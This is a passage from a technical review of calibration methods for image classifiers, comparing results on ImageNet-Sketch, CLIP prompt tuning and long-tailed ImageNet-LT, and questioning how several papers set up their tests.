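Dong and colleagues report only changes in accuracy, so the DenseNet-161's exact mean confidence on sketches is unknown. If its calibration error was all overconfidence, its mean confidence was at least 69%, even if it got every sketch wrong. With an accuracy of 24%, it would have been 93%. The DenseNet-121 that Guo, Tao and colleagues tested had that accuracy, and its mean confidence was about 44%.

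The networks' ECE on ordinary photographs would help to test this explanation. Dong and colleagues report an ECE of 1.47 points for the ViT-L on photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.11, but they report the same two numbers for its ECE on sketches after calibration with labelled sketches. The same duplication occurs for the networks they use to illustrate their two other datasets, so one set of figures is probably mislabelled.

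For a typical published network, 14 to 31 points is the better guide. The higher figures show what can happen when training badly harms calibration, and they make the effect of any remedy tested on those networks look larger.

### Calibrators fitted on photographs

Kim and Kwon fitted ordinary calibrators on clean ImageNet photographs and tested them on sketches. Their own energy method, which sets a temperature for each image from the overall level of its logits, also used some unrelated images. None of the methods used sketches. ECE in points was:

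| Network | Raw | Temperature scaling | Spline | Energy method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 21.9 | 18.8 | 21.3 | 11.5 |
| VGG16 | 22.3 | 17.3 | 20.6 | 10.2 |
| DenseNet-201 | 28.1 | 25.6 | 27.7 | 17.1 |
| WideResNet | 30.6 | 24.7 | 27.0 | 13.6 |

Temperature scaling removed between 9% and 23% of the raw error here. In the SMART paper, it left a ResNet-50 with an error of 2 points on sketches, starting from a similar raw error. This strengthens the case that Guo, Tao and colleagues fitted that temperature on sketches. Their spline removed more than half of the ResNet-50's error, while the splines here removed at most 12%, which weakens the guess that they fitted theirs on photographs.

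The energy method's calibration error was a third to almost a half lower than temperature scaling's, compared with only about a tenth lower on ImageNet-C. This may be because sketches differ enough from photographs to have unusual energies, whereas a mildly blurred photograph can have a normal one. The method's errors were still 10 to 17 points, too large for anyone who needs to act on the confidence.

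### Proximity bias

A second way to recognise an unusual image is by its proximity, the measure PIECE uses for how close an image is to its nearest neighbours. Networks tend to be more overconfident when proximity is low, which Xiong and colleagues call proximity bias.

Low-proximity images are often harder, so lower accuracy on them would prove nothing by itself. The test therefore has to compare images with the same confidence. Xiong and colleagues did this in four steps for each of 504 ImageNet networks:

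1. Sort the images by proximity into five equal groups, and keep the highest and lowest groups.
2. Draw 10,000 images from the high group and match each with an image from the low group that has nearly the same confidence.
3. Repeat in the other direction, and discard any pair whose confidences differ by more than 0.05.
4. Compare the accuracy of the two matched samples with a rank-sum test.

Over 80% of the networks showed a significant difference at the 5% level, and 72% still did after a strict correction for multiple tests. Chance alone would produce about 5% before the correction. However, the p-values are probably too small. If the test used ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, each group held only 10,000 images, so the matched samples must have included many images twice. This weakens the evidence for each individual network more than it weakens the overall pattern.

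More accurate networks tended to have a larger bias, and transformers were more biased than convolutional networks. Temperature scaling hardly changed the bias, because a single temperature adjusts two images with the same logits identically, regardless of where their neighbours are.

Overfitting is a plausible cause. Accuracy was 31.7 points higher on the training set than on the validation set for low-proximity images, but only 0.6 points higher for high-proximity images. A network can apparently memorise unusual training images, become confident about them and then misclassify new unusual ones.

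### ProCal's correction and its results on sketches

ProCal, the calibrator that Xiong and colleagues propose, estimates the chance of a correct prediction from both confidence $C$ and proximity $D$. It uses labelled validation photographs to estimate two densities. One, $f_{\text{right}}$, describes how common each combination of confidence and proximity is among correct predictions, and the other, $f_{\text{wrong}}$, does the same for wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, the new confidence is

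$$\frac{f_{\text{right}}(C, D)}{f_{\text{right}}(C, D) + \rho \, f_{\text{wrong}}(C, D)}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\text{number of wrong predictions}}{\text{number of right predictions}}.$$

Suppose a network is right on 80% of the photographs, so $\rho$ is 0.25. Two images each have a confidence of 0.90. For the one with close neighbours, the densities are 2.0 among right predictions and 0.8 among wrong ones, so ProCal gives 2.0 / (2.0 + 0.2), or 0.91. For the one with distant neighbours, the densities are 0.5 and 1.0, so ProCal gives 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or 0.67.

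ProCal uses this density ratio for calibrators whose outputs vary smoothly. For calibrators that output only a limited set of values, it groups images by confidence and proximity, then adjusts each image's confidence to close half the gap between its group's average confidence and accuracy.

Sketches should have low proximity, because ProCal looks for their neighbours among photographs. ProCal then applies the correction it learned from unusual photographs. This works only to the extent that the network's error rate on sketches is similar to its error rate on those photographs.

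The resemblance can fail if the ratio $\rho$ changes. For a ResNet-50, $\rho$ is 0.31 on photographs and 3.1 on sketches. If $\rho$ rose tenfold in the example and the densities stayed the same, the correct confidence for the second image would fall from 0.67 to 0.17. ProCal is therefore safest for networks that lose little accuracy on sketches.

Xiong and colleagues tested it on sketches with the CLIP-based ViT-L, which is probably such a network. They fitted every calibrator on ImageNet's validation photographs and tested on all 50,000 sketches. ECE in points was:

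| Calibrator | Alone | With ProCal |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw confidence) | 3.91 | 1.96 |
| Temperature scaling | 7.60 | 2.38 |
| Ensemble temperature scaling | 3.16 | 2.07 |
| Parameterised temperature scaling | 1.62 | 1.60 |
| The same, with nearest neighbours | 3.14 | 1.15 |
| Multi-isotonic regression | 0.28 | 1.22 |

Temperature scaling almost doubled the raw error. ProCal halved the raw error and also undid most of the increase from temperature scaling. The ViT-L was probably underconfident on photographs, so the fitted temperature raised its confidence on sketches too.

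Multi-isotonic regression, which fits a rising step-like curve, did better without ProCal. Its calibration error of 0.28 points must involve some luck, since even a perfectly calibrated network would average about 0.5 points on 50,000 images if its confidences were evenly spread. The 0.28 figure also leaves out errors that cancel between images of high and low proximity. PIECE counts these errors, and by that measure adding ProCal reduced the error from 4.24 points to 2.73.

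The sketch results cover only one network, which was already well calibrated, so they do not show that ProCal can correct a raw error of 20 or 30 points.

### Importance weighting and the lack of overlap

Someone with unlabelled sketches can estimate how they differ from photographs and adjust the calibrator accordingly. The table gives Dong and colleagues' results for several such methods on their unusually overconfident networks. ECE is in points, averaged over ten runs.

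| Method | Sketches used | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-161 | ViT-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw confidence) | None | 64.3 | 69.1 | 55.8 |
| Temperature scaling | None | 62.8 | 68.3 | 53.7 |
| TransCal | Unlabelled | 60.1 | 58.4 | 32.7 |
| Distributionally robust learning | Unlabelled | 33.3 | 36.9 | 27.1 |
| PseudoCal | Unlabelled | 17.3 | 13.2 | 15.7 |
| Expectation consistency loss | Unlabelled | 14.6 | 11.7 | 12.9 |
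| Training on a smoothed ECE | Labelled | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

TransCal, from 2020, uses importance weighting. If photographs have density $p(x)$ and sketches have density $q(x)$, the average of any loss $\ell$ over sketches equals a weighted average over photographs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{sketches}}[\ell(X)] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{photographs}}\bigl[w(X)\,\ell(X)\bigr], \qquad w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

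This allows one to fit a temperature for sketches using only labelled photographs. It assumes covariate shift.

A common way to estimate the weights is to train a second classifier to tell sketches from photographs, using equal numbers of each. If it gives an image a probability $s$ of being a sketch, the image's weight is $s/(1-s)$. A photograph rated at 0.5 gets a weight of 1, and one rated at 0.999 gets a weight of 999.

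Photographs and black-and-white drawings are easy to tell apart, so nearly all photographs get tiny weights and a few get enormous ones. Suppose that, of 25,000 photographs, 25 look much like sketches and have a weight of 900, while the rest have a weight of 0.1. The 25 then carry 90% of the total weight. A standard formula gives the number of equally weighted images that would be as informative:

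$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\bigl(\sum_i w_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx 31.$$

The temperature would depend on about 31 images out of 25,000. A slight error in the second classifier's output could also make a large weight several times larger, since an output of 0.999 gives a weight of 999 and an output of 0.9999 gives 9,999.

More photographs would help with that problem but not with sketches that resemble no photograph. For those sketches, $p(x)$ is zero, so the weight is undefined, and no labelled image provides evidence of how often the network is right.

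The results for the two convolutional networks fit this account, because TransCal removed almost none of their error. For the ViT-L, however, it removed 23 points. This may be because the features of a large transformer overlap more between photographs and sketches, but Dong and colleagues do not test this.

PACS, a smaller dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, provides some further evidence. When the networks trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons, TransCal roughly halved the error on sketches, for example from 23.1 to 11.4 points for a ResNet-50. This is expected, because cartoons and paintings add labelled images that are closer to sketches. But when photographs were the unlabelled set, TransCal barely helped two of the three networks, so overlap between the labelled and unlabelled images is probably not the whole explanation.

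Distributionally robust learning uses the inverse ratio, $p(x)/q(x)$, to make predictions less confident where similar photographs are rare. This ratio shrinks towards zero for unfamiliar sketches instead of growing very large, which may be why the method did much better than TransCal. The method still left errors of 27 to 37 points.

### PseudoCal: blending unlabelled sketches

PseudoCal (2024) makes a labelled fitting set from unlabelled sketches, which avoids the need for density ratios. It blends pairs of sketches, for instance 65% of one with 35% of another, and labels each blend with the class the network predicts for the dominant sketch. It then fits a temperature on the blends.

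The network will often predict a different class for the blend than for the dominant sketch, and PseudoCal counts that as a mistake. If the sketches that the network gets wrong are those near the boundary between two classes, blending will often push them over it. The error rate on the blends can then resemble the unknown error rate on the sketches.

The assigned labels may be wrong, and an ordinary network misclassifies about three in four sketches. PseudoCal can still work if the blends have roughly the right error rate at each confidence level. It will fail if the network confidently misclassifies many sketches, because blends of those sketches will be counted as confident, correct predictions.

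In these tests PseudoCal's errors were 13 to 17 points, much lower than those of the methods based on density ratios. They were 17 to 45 points lower than TransCal's, a gap far too large to come from differences between runs.

### The expectation consistency loss

Dong and colleagues change how the network is trained instead of fitting a calibrator afterwards. Their method builds on the condition they derived for when calibration carries over to a new set of images.

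The derivation is short. Let $r(x)$ be the true chance that the network's prediction for image $x$ is right. The network computes its confidence $C$ from $x$, so once $x$ is known, $C$ adds no information. The accuracy at confidence $c$ is therefore the average of $r$ over the images that receive it:

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{right} \mid C = c) = \int r(x)\, p(x \mid c)\, dx = \mathbb{E}[\,r(X) \mid C = c\,].$$

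Under covariate shift, $r(x)$ is the same for photographs and sketches. The accuracy at each confidence can differ only if the two sets put different images at that confidence, and it agrees exactly when the two averages agree. The loss measures the disagreement, with weights given by how many sketches have each confidence:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{C \sim \text{sketches}} \Bigl|\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{photographs}}[\,r(X) \mid C\,] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{sketches}}[\,r(X) \mid C\,] \,\Bigr|.$$

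If the loss is zero, the network is as well calibrated on sketches as it is on photographs with the same confidence, but it may be poorly calibrated on both. By the triangle inequality, the calibration error on sketches is at most $L$ plus the error on photographs, reweighted to match the sketches' confidences. This bound is small only if both terms are small.

$r(x)$ is unknown, so Dong and colleagues add a small second output layer that estimates the probability that the main prediction is correct. They train and calibrate this layer on labelled photographs. Suppose that, among images with a confidence of 0.90, its estimates average 0.85 for photographs and 0.35 for sketches. The gap of 0.50 adds to the loss. Training can close the gap by lowering the model's confidence on those sketches until they fall in the same bin as photographs that it also classifies correctly about 35% of the time.

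Small batches make this loss hard to compute. With 15 bins, a batch of 100 images has about seven images per bin, so chance differences between the two sets look like real gaps. The method therefore keeps a running average for each bin. It also scales $L$ so that it influences training about as much as the ordinary classification loss does.

The weak point is the second output layer. It learns to predict whether the network is right from photographs alone but is then applied to sketches, so its own scores may be miscalibrated under the shift. If it is overconfident on sketches, the loss will understate the gap. Training could also lower the loss by making this layer give sketches the same scores as photographs, whether or not the network is as accurate on them. The theorem does not exclude this, since it concerns the true $r(x)$.

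On ImageNet-Sketch, the method left calibration errors of 11.7 to 14.6 points. It beat PseudoCal by 1.5 to 2.8 points, several times the uncertainty in the ten-run averages. Accuracy also rose by about one point. However, the method requires retraining the network, whereas PseudoCal only fits a temperature.

These reductions are large, but they start from very high errors, and the final errors are ordinary. The two versions of ViT-B that Guo, Tao and colleagues tested had raw errors of 14 and 17 points. Kim and Kwon reached 10 to 17 points with convolutional networks, without using any sketches. A fair test of the new loss would start from networks with a normal level of overconfidence.

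Labels still made the biggest difference. Training on a smoothed ECE with labelled sketches reduced the calibration error of all three networks to about 1.5 points, roughly a tenth of the error left by the best method without labels.

Dong and colleagues also report class-wise calibration errors, such as a fall from 23.4 to 10.7 points for DenseNet-161. Class-wise error averaged over 1,000 classes cannot exceed 0.2 points, so these figures must follow another definition, perhaps a sum over classes, and are not comparable with averaged ones.

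### Image-text models: zero-shot and prompt-tuned

CLIP can classify images without any training on ImageNet's labels, which is called zero-shot classification. It turns each class name into a sentence such as "a photo of a goblet" and computes a list of numbers, an embedding, for the sentence and another for the image. The probability of class $k$ depends on the cosine similarity $s_k$ between the two:

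$$p_k = \frac{e^{\tau s_k}}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_j}}.$$

The scale $\tau$ comes from CLIP's original training and acts like the inverse of a temperature.

Prompt tuning adapts CLIP by replacing the words around the class name with a few learned vectors and keeping the network fixed. Researchers usually tune on half of the classes, called base classes, and test on both these and the other half, called novel classes. Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* that prompt tuning typically makes CLIP underconfident on base classes and overconfident on novel ones.

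Ahamed, Ansaff and colleagues (2026), in *M-PFT*, explain the pattern by two changes in the class embeddings. The embeddings of different classes move closer together, and each one drifts away from its original position. The first change limits confidence. If $\theta$ is the angle between the embeddings of the predicted class and the runner-up, then

$$\left|\log \frac{p_1}{p_2}\right| \le 2\tau \sin\frac{\theta}{2}.$$

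With $\tau$ at 100, close to CLIP's value, an angle of one degree limits the ratio to 5.7, so the confidence cannot exceed 0.85 however clear the image is. The second change can inflate the similarity scores of novel classes, which were not checked during tuning.

M-PFT adds a penalty for each change. The first increases with the similarity between each class and its closest neighbour, and the second with the angle between each embedding and its original. In tests on ten other datasets with one prompt-tuning method, the first penalty alone lowered ECE on base classes from 3.3 points to 2.5 but raised it on novel classes from 6.2 to 6.8. Using both penalties gave 2.8 on base classes and 4.1 on novel classes.

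Prompt tuning can also make calibration much worse. Across the ten datasets, CoOp, a simple version, raised the average ECE on novel classes from CLIP's 4.7 points to 12.6. M-PFT brought it back down to 4.8, which is no better than CLIP before tuning.

On ImageNet-Sketch, M-PFT reduced the ECE of a CLIP ViT-B/16 from 3.94 points to 2.02 on base classes and from 3.73 to 2.05 on novel classes. Ahamed and colleagues tuned the model on 16 photographs per base class and used no sketches. Their discussion does not make clear whether the starting figures are for zero-shot CLIP or ordinary prompt tuning. Either way, they are far below the 14 to 31 points of networks trained only on ImageNet.

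These figures are not comparable with errors measured on 1,000 classes, because each half has only 500. Suppose CLIP gives a sketch a probability of 0.50 for "goblet", 0.30 for "red wine" and 0.20 for all other classes combined. If the other half of the classes includes "red wine" and accounts for 0.10 of the remaining 0.20, the confidence in "goblet" rises to 0.50 / 0.60, or 0.83. Accuracy also rises, because the network can no longer confuse the two, so the ECE could move in either direction.

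The zero-shot results may not even be comparable with the tuned ones in the same paper. Ahamed and colleagues report that zero-shot CLIP averages 60.52% accuracy over several shifted versions of ImageNet, on both the base and the novel classes. Identical accuracy on two separate sets of classes would be a strange coincidence. Ordinary prompt tuning averages 70.2% on base classes and 69.0% on novel ones. A gain of more than 8 points on classes that the tuning never used is hard to believe, so the zero-shot accuracy probably comes from a test on all 1,000 classes. If the zero-shot ECE of about 4 points comes from the same test, the number of classes could explain part of its difference from the tuned models' 2 to 3 points.

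## Testing calibration under class imbalance

Papers use the name ImageNet-LT for two tests. In one, researchers train a network on the long-tailed sample and test it on balanced data. In the other, they take a network already trained on all of ImageNet and test it on ImageNet-LT images. Only the first measures how unequal class sizes affect calibration. In the second, the network was not trained on unequal classes, and there is no distribution shift because ImageNet-LT's test images are ImageNet's validation photographs.

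### Telling the two tests apart

A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-LT is less accurate and less well calibrated than one trained on all of ImageNet. Aimar (2023) reports 47.2% accuracy for a ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way on ImageNet-LT, and 60.8% for the best method in the same comparison. A ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet gets about 76% of the same photographs right. In *Making Reliable and Flexible Decisions in Long-tailed Classification*, Li and Zhang (2025) report an ECE of 18.4 points for the raw confidence of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-LT, about five times the error of an ordinary ImageNet model.

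The SMART paper ran the second test. Guo, Tao and colleagues give the ResNet-50 an accuracy of 76.04% on ImageNet-LT and 76.16% on ImageNet, with raw ECEs of 3.63 and 3.65 points. For ViT-B/16, the raw ECEs are 5.58 and 5.62. They also state that they used already trained networks for ImageNet and its variants. Their ImageNet-LT results, with ECE in points, are:

| Network | Accuracy (%) | Raw | Temperature scaling | Class-wise temperatures | Spline | ProCal | SMART |
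|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.0 | 3.63 | 2.01 | 2.17 | 0.56 | 1.12 | 0.56 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.3 | 2.50 | 1.80 | 1.88 | 0.79 | 1.79 | 0.81 |
| Wide-ResNet | 78.4 | 5.40 | 2.99 | 2.87 | 0.81 | 1.28 | 0.53 |
| Swin-B | 83.0 | 4.69 | 3.98 | 1.50 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.0 | 5.58 | 3.73 | 1.43 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.9 | 6.28 | 3.98 | 2.12 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.60 |

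Guo, Tao and colleagues conclude from these results that the spline works better under class imbalance than under other shifts, and that separate temperatures for each class are not enough to handle imbalance. The results don't support either conclusion, because the training data were balanced and, as far as the figures show, so were the test data.

The table still serves as a repeat of the ImageNet experiment, because it most likely applies the same networks to different random splits of the same photographs. SMART's ECE for DenseNet-121 was 0.57 points the first time and 0.81 the second, which moves it from clearly ahead of the spline to slightly behind. With class-wise temperatures, ViT-B/16 had an ECE of 4.65 points the first time and 1.43 the second. Differences of a few tenths of a point between good calibrators are therefore not reliable, and ECE with class-wise temperatures can vary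 by whole points.

ProCal's column in this table has the same limitation. Xiong and colleagues also list ImageNet-LT among their long-tailed datasets, and accuracy is again the first thing to check there. By default, ProCal looks for an image's neighbours in the validation set, but ImageNet-LT's validation set has 20 images of every class, so images from rare classes need not look isolated. If it searched the training set instead, a class with five images could not supply the ten neighbours ProCal needs, and images from that class would usually have low proximity.

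### Quantile scaling and a skewed fitting set

A third kind of test seems to appear in Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*. Their calibrator ranks each image's confidence against those of the fitting images and sets the temperature from the rank:

$$T(x) = a\,\bigl(1 - q(x)\bigr) + b.$$

Here $q(x)$ is the share of fitting images whose confidence is no higher than that of image $x$, and $a$ and $b$ are positive numbers chosen to minimise the negative log-likelihood. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 1$, an image at the 20th percentile gets a temperature of 1.4 and one at the 90th percentile gets 1.05.

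The table shows their ECEs in points. In each pair, the first figure is for ImageNet and the second for ImageNet-LT.

| Network | Raw | Temperature scaling | Quantile scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3.71, 3.71 | 2.26, 4.16 | 1.58, 2.68 |
| ResNet-18 | 2.61, 2.61 | 1.86, 2.86 | 1.34, 2.01 |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.61, 2.61 | 1.89, 2.73 | 1.71, 1.62 |
| ViT-S | 2.11, 2.81 | 1.95, 3.51 | 1.13, 1.93 |
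| ViT-B | 5.77, 5.77 | 3.28, 5.28 | 2.49, 3.59 |

Four of the five raw errors are identical, so these must be ordinary ImageNet models tested on the same photographs. The differing figure, for ViT-S, may be a misprint, since its errors with equal-mass bins are 2.01 and 1.97. The same paper also reports the effect of training on unequal classes with a smaller dataset, CIFAR-100. Raw ECE was 8 to 11 points with ordinary training, 19 to 24 when the largest class had 10 times as many images as the smallest, and 46 to 53 when it had 100 times as many.

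But temperature scaling gave different results on ImageNet and ImageNet-LT, so the fitting images differed. Chakraborty and colleagues describe the fitting set in their long-tailed tests as highly skewed. It may have come from ImageNet-LT's training images. An ordinary ImageNet model has already trained on those, so the fitted temperature would be too low, which would explain why temperature scaling made four of the five networks worse. If so, the ImageNet-LT figures usefully show how well a calibrator works with an unsuitable fitting set, but they don't show the effect of training on unequal classes.

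The CIFAR-100 results do involve such training, but one is surprising. For the ResNet-50 with 100-fold imbalance, temperature scaling left an ECE of 44.3 points and quantile scaling left 5.1. Quantile scaling becomes temperature scaling as its extra parameter $a$ approaches zero, and both minimise the same loss. If the network was overconfident throughout, quantile scaling lowered mean confidence on the test images by at least 39 points more than temperature scaling did. That is possible if most test images rank far below the fitting images in confidence, but anyone relying on the result should first confirm that both methods used the same fitting images.

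### The frequency correction

When a network does learn from unequal classes, part of its error on balanced data is predictable. Suppose class $y$ has $n_y$ of the $N$ training images. By Bayes' rule, an ideal network trained on them outputs

$$p_y = \frac{P(x \mid y)\; n_y / N}{P_{\text{train}}(x)}.$$

Moving to a balanced test set with $K$ classes is a label shift, so $P(x \mid y)$ does not change. The right answer there is

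$$P_{\text{balanced}}(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid y)\; / K}{P_{\text{balanced}}(x)}.$$

Dividing the second expression by the first leaves $1/n_y$ times a factor that is the same for every class. To correct the output, one therefore divides each probability by its class's number of training images and rescales:

$$P_{\text{balanced}}(y \mid x) = \frac{p_y / n_y}{\sum_j p_j / n_j}.$$

Suppose the network gives 0.8 to a class with 100 training images and 0.2 to a class with 20. Dividing each probability by its class's image count gives 0.008 and 0.010, which rescale to 0.44 and 0.56. The network was 36 points overconfident and predicted the wrong class. If the 0.8 had gone to the smaller class, the corrected value would be 0.95, making the network 15 points underconfident. An ideal network trained on unequal classes is thus overconfident when it predicts a common class and underconfident when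 it predicts a rare one.

In ImageNet-LT, the largest class has 256 times as many training images as the smallest. If these were the only two possible classes, adjusting for equal class frequencies would lower a predicted probability of 0.99 for the largest class to 0.28.

No single temperature can make this correction, because a temperature never changes which class ranks highest. Quantile scaling and SMART have the same limitation, since they give two images the same temperature if their confidences or margins match, even if one image's confidence needs to fall by 36 points and the other's needs to rise by 15.

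The correction also assumes that the classes will be equally common in use. If rare classes stay as rare as they were in training, the correction makes the probabilities worse. Benchmark designers choose balanced test sets, usually so that rare classes count as much as common ones. When the new frequencies are unknown, one can estimate them from the network's predictions on unlabelled images and a table of how often it confuses each pair of classes. With 1,000 classes and few spare images of the rare ones, that table is hard to estimate well.

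### Why real networks stay miscalibrated

The correction is exact only if the network outputs the true probabilities for its training distribution, which real networks do not. Five training images show little of how much a class can vary, so the network may confidently assign an unusual member of that class to another class, an error that dividing by class sizes cannot fix.

Large networks also overfit. Once a network gives the correct class a probability close to 1 on nearly every training image, its outputs reflect the class frequencies less accurately, so the correction may be too strong or too weak. The overfitting is probably worst for rare classes, since Xiong and colleagues found it mostly on images with few close neighbours, even in networks trained on classes of roughly equal size.

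An overfitted network usually needs a temperature as well as the frequency correction, and their order matters. For example, an overconfident network might give the classes above 0.94 and 0.06 when it should give 0.8 and 0.2. A temperature of 2 restores 0.8 and 0.2, and the frequency correction then gives 0.44 and 0.56. In the opposite order, the results are 0.64 and 0.36, so the wrong class still has the higher probability. The temperature should therefore come first if it is fitted on held-out images with the training frequencies. If only balanced images are available, the temperature should still come first, but it should be fitted to calibrate the probabilities that result after the frequency correction.

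Another detail to report is which of these images were used to fit the calibrator. ImageNet-LT's validation set is balanced, like the test set, so fitting on it uses information about the test class frequencies and makes the calibrator target-fitted in that respect. The stricter alternative is to fit on a held-out part of the long-tailed training sample. Holding out a fifth would give about 23,000 images, but only one from a class that has five.

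### Logit adjustment

The most direct method builds the frequency correction into the network. Dividing a probability by $n_y$ is the same as subtracting $\log n_y$ from the logit, so one can subtract it after training:

$$z_y' = z_y - \tau \log n_y.$$

The strength $\tau$ is 1 in theory, but researchers often tune it because real networks don't match the theory exactly. Alternatively, balanced softmax adds $\log n_y$ to each logit in the training loss and leaves it out at test time. The network then doesn't need to learn the class frequencies, because the loss already includes them.

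The number of images in a large class may overstate how much a model can learn from it, because many of the images are similar. Li and Zhang discuss an alternative, the effective number of images, which is $(1 - \beta^{n})/(1 - \beta)$ for a class of $n$ images. With $\beta = 0.999$, a class of 1,280 images counts as about 722 and a class of 5 still counts as 5, so the ratio between them falls from 256 to about 145. When Li and Zhang used these quantities to weight the training loss on CIFAR-100-LT, plain counts gave the best accuracy by a small margin.

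Aimar gives the following percent accuracies on ImageNet-LT for classes with many, a medium number of, and few training images. ResNeXt-50 is a variant of ResNet-50.

| Method | Network | Many | Medium | Few | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | ResNeXt-50 | 68.1 | 41.5 | 14.0 | 48.0 |
| Balanced softmax | ResNeXt-50 | 64.1 | 48.2 | 33.4 | 52.3 |
| Ordinary training | ResNet-50 | 66.5 | 40.5 | 15.9 | 47.2 |
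| MiSLAS | ResNet-50 | 61.7 | 51.3 | 35.8 | 52.7 |

Balanced softmax more than doubles accuracy on the rarest classes and lowers it by 4 points on the most common, as one would expect from removing a bias towards common classes. It should also reduce ECE, since lower confidence in common classes and higher overall accuracy both reduce overconfidence. But the accuracy results alone can't confirm this, because a network can rank the classes correctly and still assign much too high a probability to the top one.

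### Smoothing, class-wise temperatures and transfer

Zhong, Cui and colleagues (2021) designed MiSLAS, the last method in that table, with calibration in mind. They had observed that a network's overconfidence in a class depends on how many images the class has. They train in two stages, first the whole network on the long-tailed images and then the final classifier on batches that sample the classes more evenly. In the second stage they use label-aware smoothing, which smooths the labels of common classes more than those of rare ones.

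If the smoothing is 0.2 for the largest class and zero for the smallest, the target is 0.8 for an image of the largest class and 1 for an image of the smallest. This pushes confidence in the right direction for both. Unlike the frequency correction, though, it has no formula for how much smoothing each class needs, so someone has to choose the amounts. Evenly sampled batches also make it easy for the network to memorise images from the rarest classes, because an image from a class of 5 appears 256 times as often as an image from a class of 1,280.

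*Rethinking Classifier Re-Training in Long-Tailed Recognition* (2025), a second paper on smoothing, proposes label over-smoothing, which gives the true class a target only slightly above $1/K$. The method needs no class frequencies and had the best accuracy on ImageNet-LT at the time, but it can leave a network badly calibrated. With 1,000 classes, a network that matched a target of, say, 0.01 would have a confidence of about 0.01 while classifying perhaps half the images correctly, for an ECE near 50 points. Its confidence would need to be recalibrated before it could be used to estimate accuracy.

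Class-wise temperatures divide each class's logit by its own number. They are a poor substitute for the frequency correction, which adds a constant to each logit, because dividing leaves a logit of zero unchanged and moves positive and negative logits in opposite directions. Fitting 1,000 temperatures also takes a lot of data. If Guo, Tao and colleagues fitted them on 10,000 photographs, each class had about ten, which may explain why the results varied so much between their two runs. The method can also change predictions. For example, temperatures of 2 and 1.5 turn logits of 4 and 3.5 into 2 and 2.33, so the second class overtakes the first. In the ImageNet-LT table above, class-wise temperatures lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 0.8 points.

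In 2023, Chen and Su proposed a way around the shortage of data. Their fitting images are long-tailed and their test images are balanced, so they weight each fitting image by how common such images are in the test set relative to the fitting set, and then fit a temperature. The weights require an estimate of how each class's images are spread in the network's feature space. A rare class has too few images for that, so the method also uses information from the common classes. This is sensible if a rare class varies in much the same ways as a common one, as a rare breed of dog might, but less so if it resembles no common class. The method still fits a single temperature, so it can get the average confidence right on balanced data but cannot adjust common and rare predictions differently.

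### RF-DLC and RefCal

Papers on two recent methods report calibration errors for networks trained on ImageNet-LT. The first method, Li and Zhang's RF-DLC, trains a small group of networks that share their early layers, and adds a loss term that pushes the networks apart so that they make different mistakes. It weights each training image by $1/n_y$, so that the loss over a long-tailed sample estimates the loss over a balanced one. An image from a class of 20 counts five times as much as an image from a class of 100. The justification, as with the frequency correction, is that images of a given class look alike in training and testing.

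RF-DLC's ECE on ImageNet-LT was 8.7 points, compared with 18.4 for raw confidence. The loss weights may not account for most of this difference. Averaging several networks reduces overconfidence by itself, and a network that fits every training image almost perfectly has little loss left to weight. The two ECEs are also computed from different scores. RF-DLC measures uncertainty by the entropy of the averaged probabilities, which is how spread out they are. Entropy is not a probability of being right, so the ECE depends on how one converts it into a confidence.

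The second method is RefCal, from Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration*. It first trains a network to place images of the same class close together and images of different classes far apart. It then freezes that network and trains a linear classifier on top, using any of several losses meant to improve calibration. For a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet-LT, ECE in points was:

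| Loss or calibrator | Alone | With RefCal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 16.1 | 10.8 |
| Ordinary loss, then temperature scaling | 9.1 | 6.1 |
| MMCE, a penalty on calibration error | 15.9 | 10.6 |
| Focal loss with MDCA, another such penalty | 8.0 | 7.3 |
| Label smoothing | 6.1 | 8.5 |
| Margin-based label smoothing | 4.2 | 8.6 |

RefCal lowers ECE by a third with the ordinary loss but raises it with both kinds of label smoothing. Margin-based label smoothing without RefCal has the lowest ECE in the table, at 4.2 points. It smooths only where the logits are far apart, and it is simpler and needs less compute than RefCal, whose first stage alone takes 1,000 passes through the training data. These results give no reason to choose RefCal for someone who cares only about ECE on ImageNet-LT. RefCal also hardly changes accuracy, which rises from 41.8% to 42.2% with the ordinary loss.

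Hebbalaguppe and colleagues also aim to improve how well confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones. They measure this by the area under a curve (AUC), which fell slightly on ImageNet-LT, from 98.3 to 98.1. Values that high are implausible for a network that is wrong more than half the time, and Li and Zhang report an AUC of only 84 for raw confidence on the same dataset. The RefCal figure probably measures how well the probabilities separate the classes from one another, so it does not test whether RefCal achieves this aim.

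RefCal doesn't correct for class sizes. Its first stage may even favour common classes, because an image from a class of 1,280 can be drawn towards 1,279 others, but an image from a class of 5 towards only four. Subtracting $\log n_y$ from the logits afterwards would be easy to test.

### How the overall ECE hides errors on rare classes

The overall ECE can hide large errors on rare classes because opposite errors cancel. Take 1,000 test images that all have a confidence of 0.70, grouped by the class the network predicts:

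| Predicted class | Images | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 600 | 0.62 | +8 |
| Middle | 300 | 0.78 | −8 |
| Tail | 100 | 0.94 | −24 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.70 | 0 |

The overall ECE is zero, although confidence and accuracy differ by at least 8 points in every group. The classifier is overconfident on common classes and underconfident on rare ones, which is the pattern the frequency mechanism produces.

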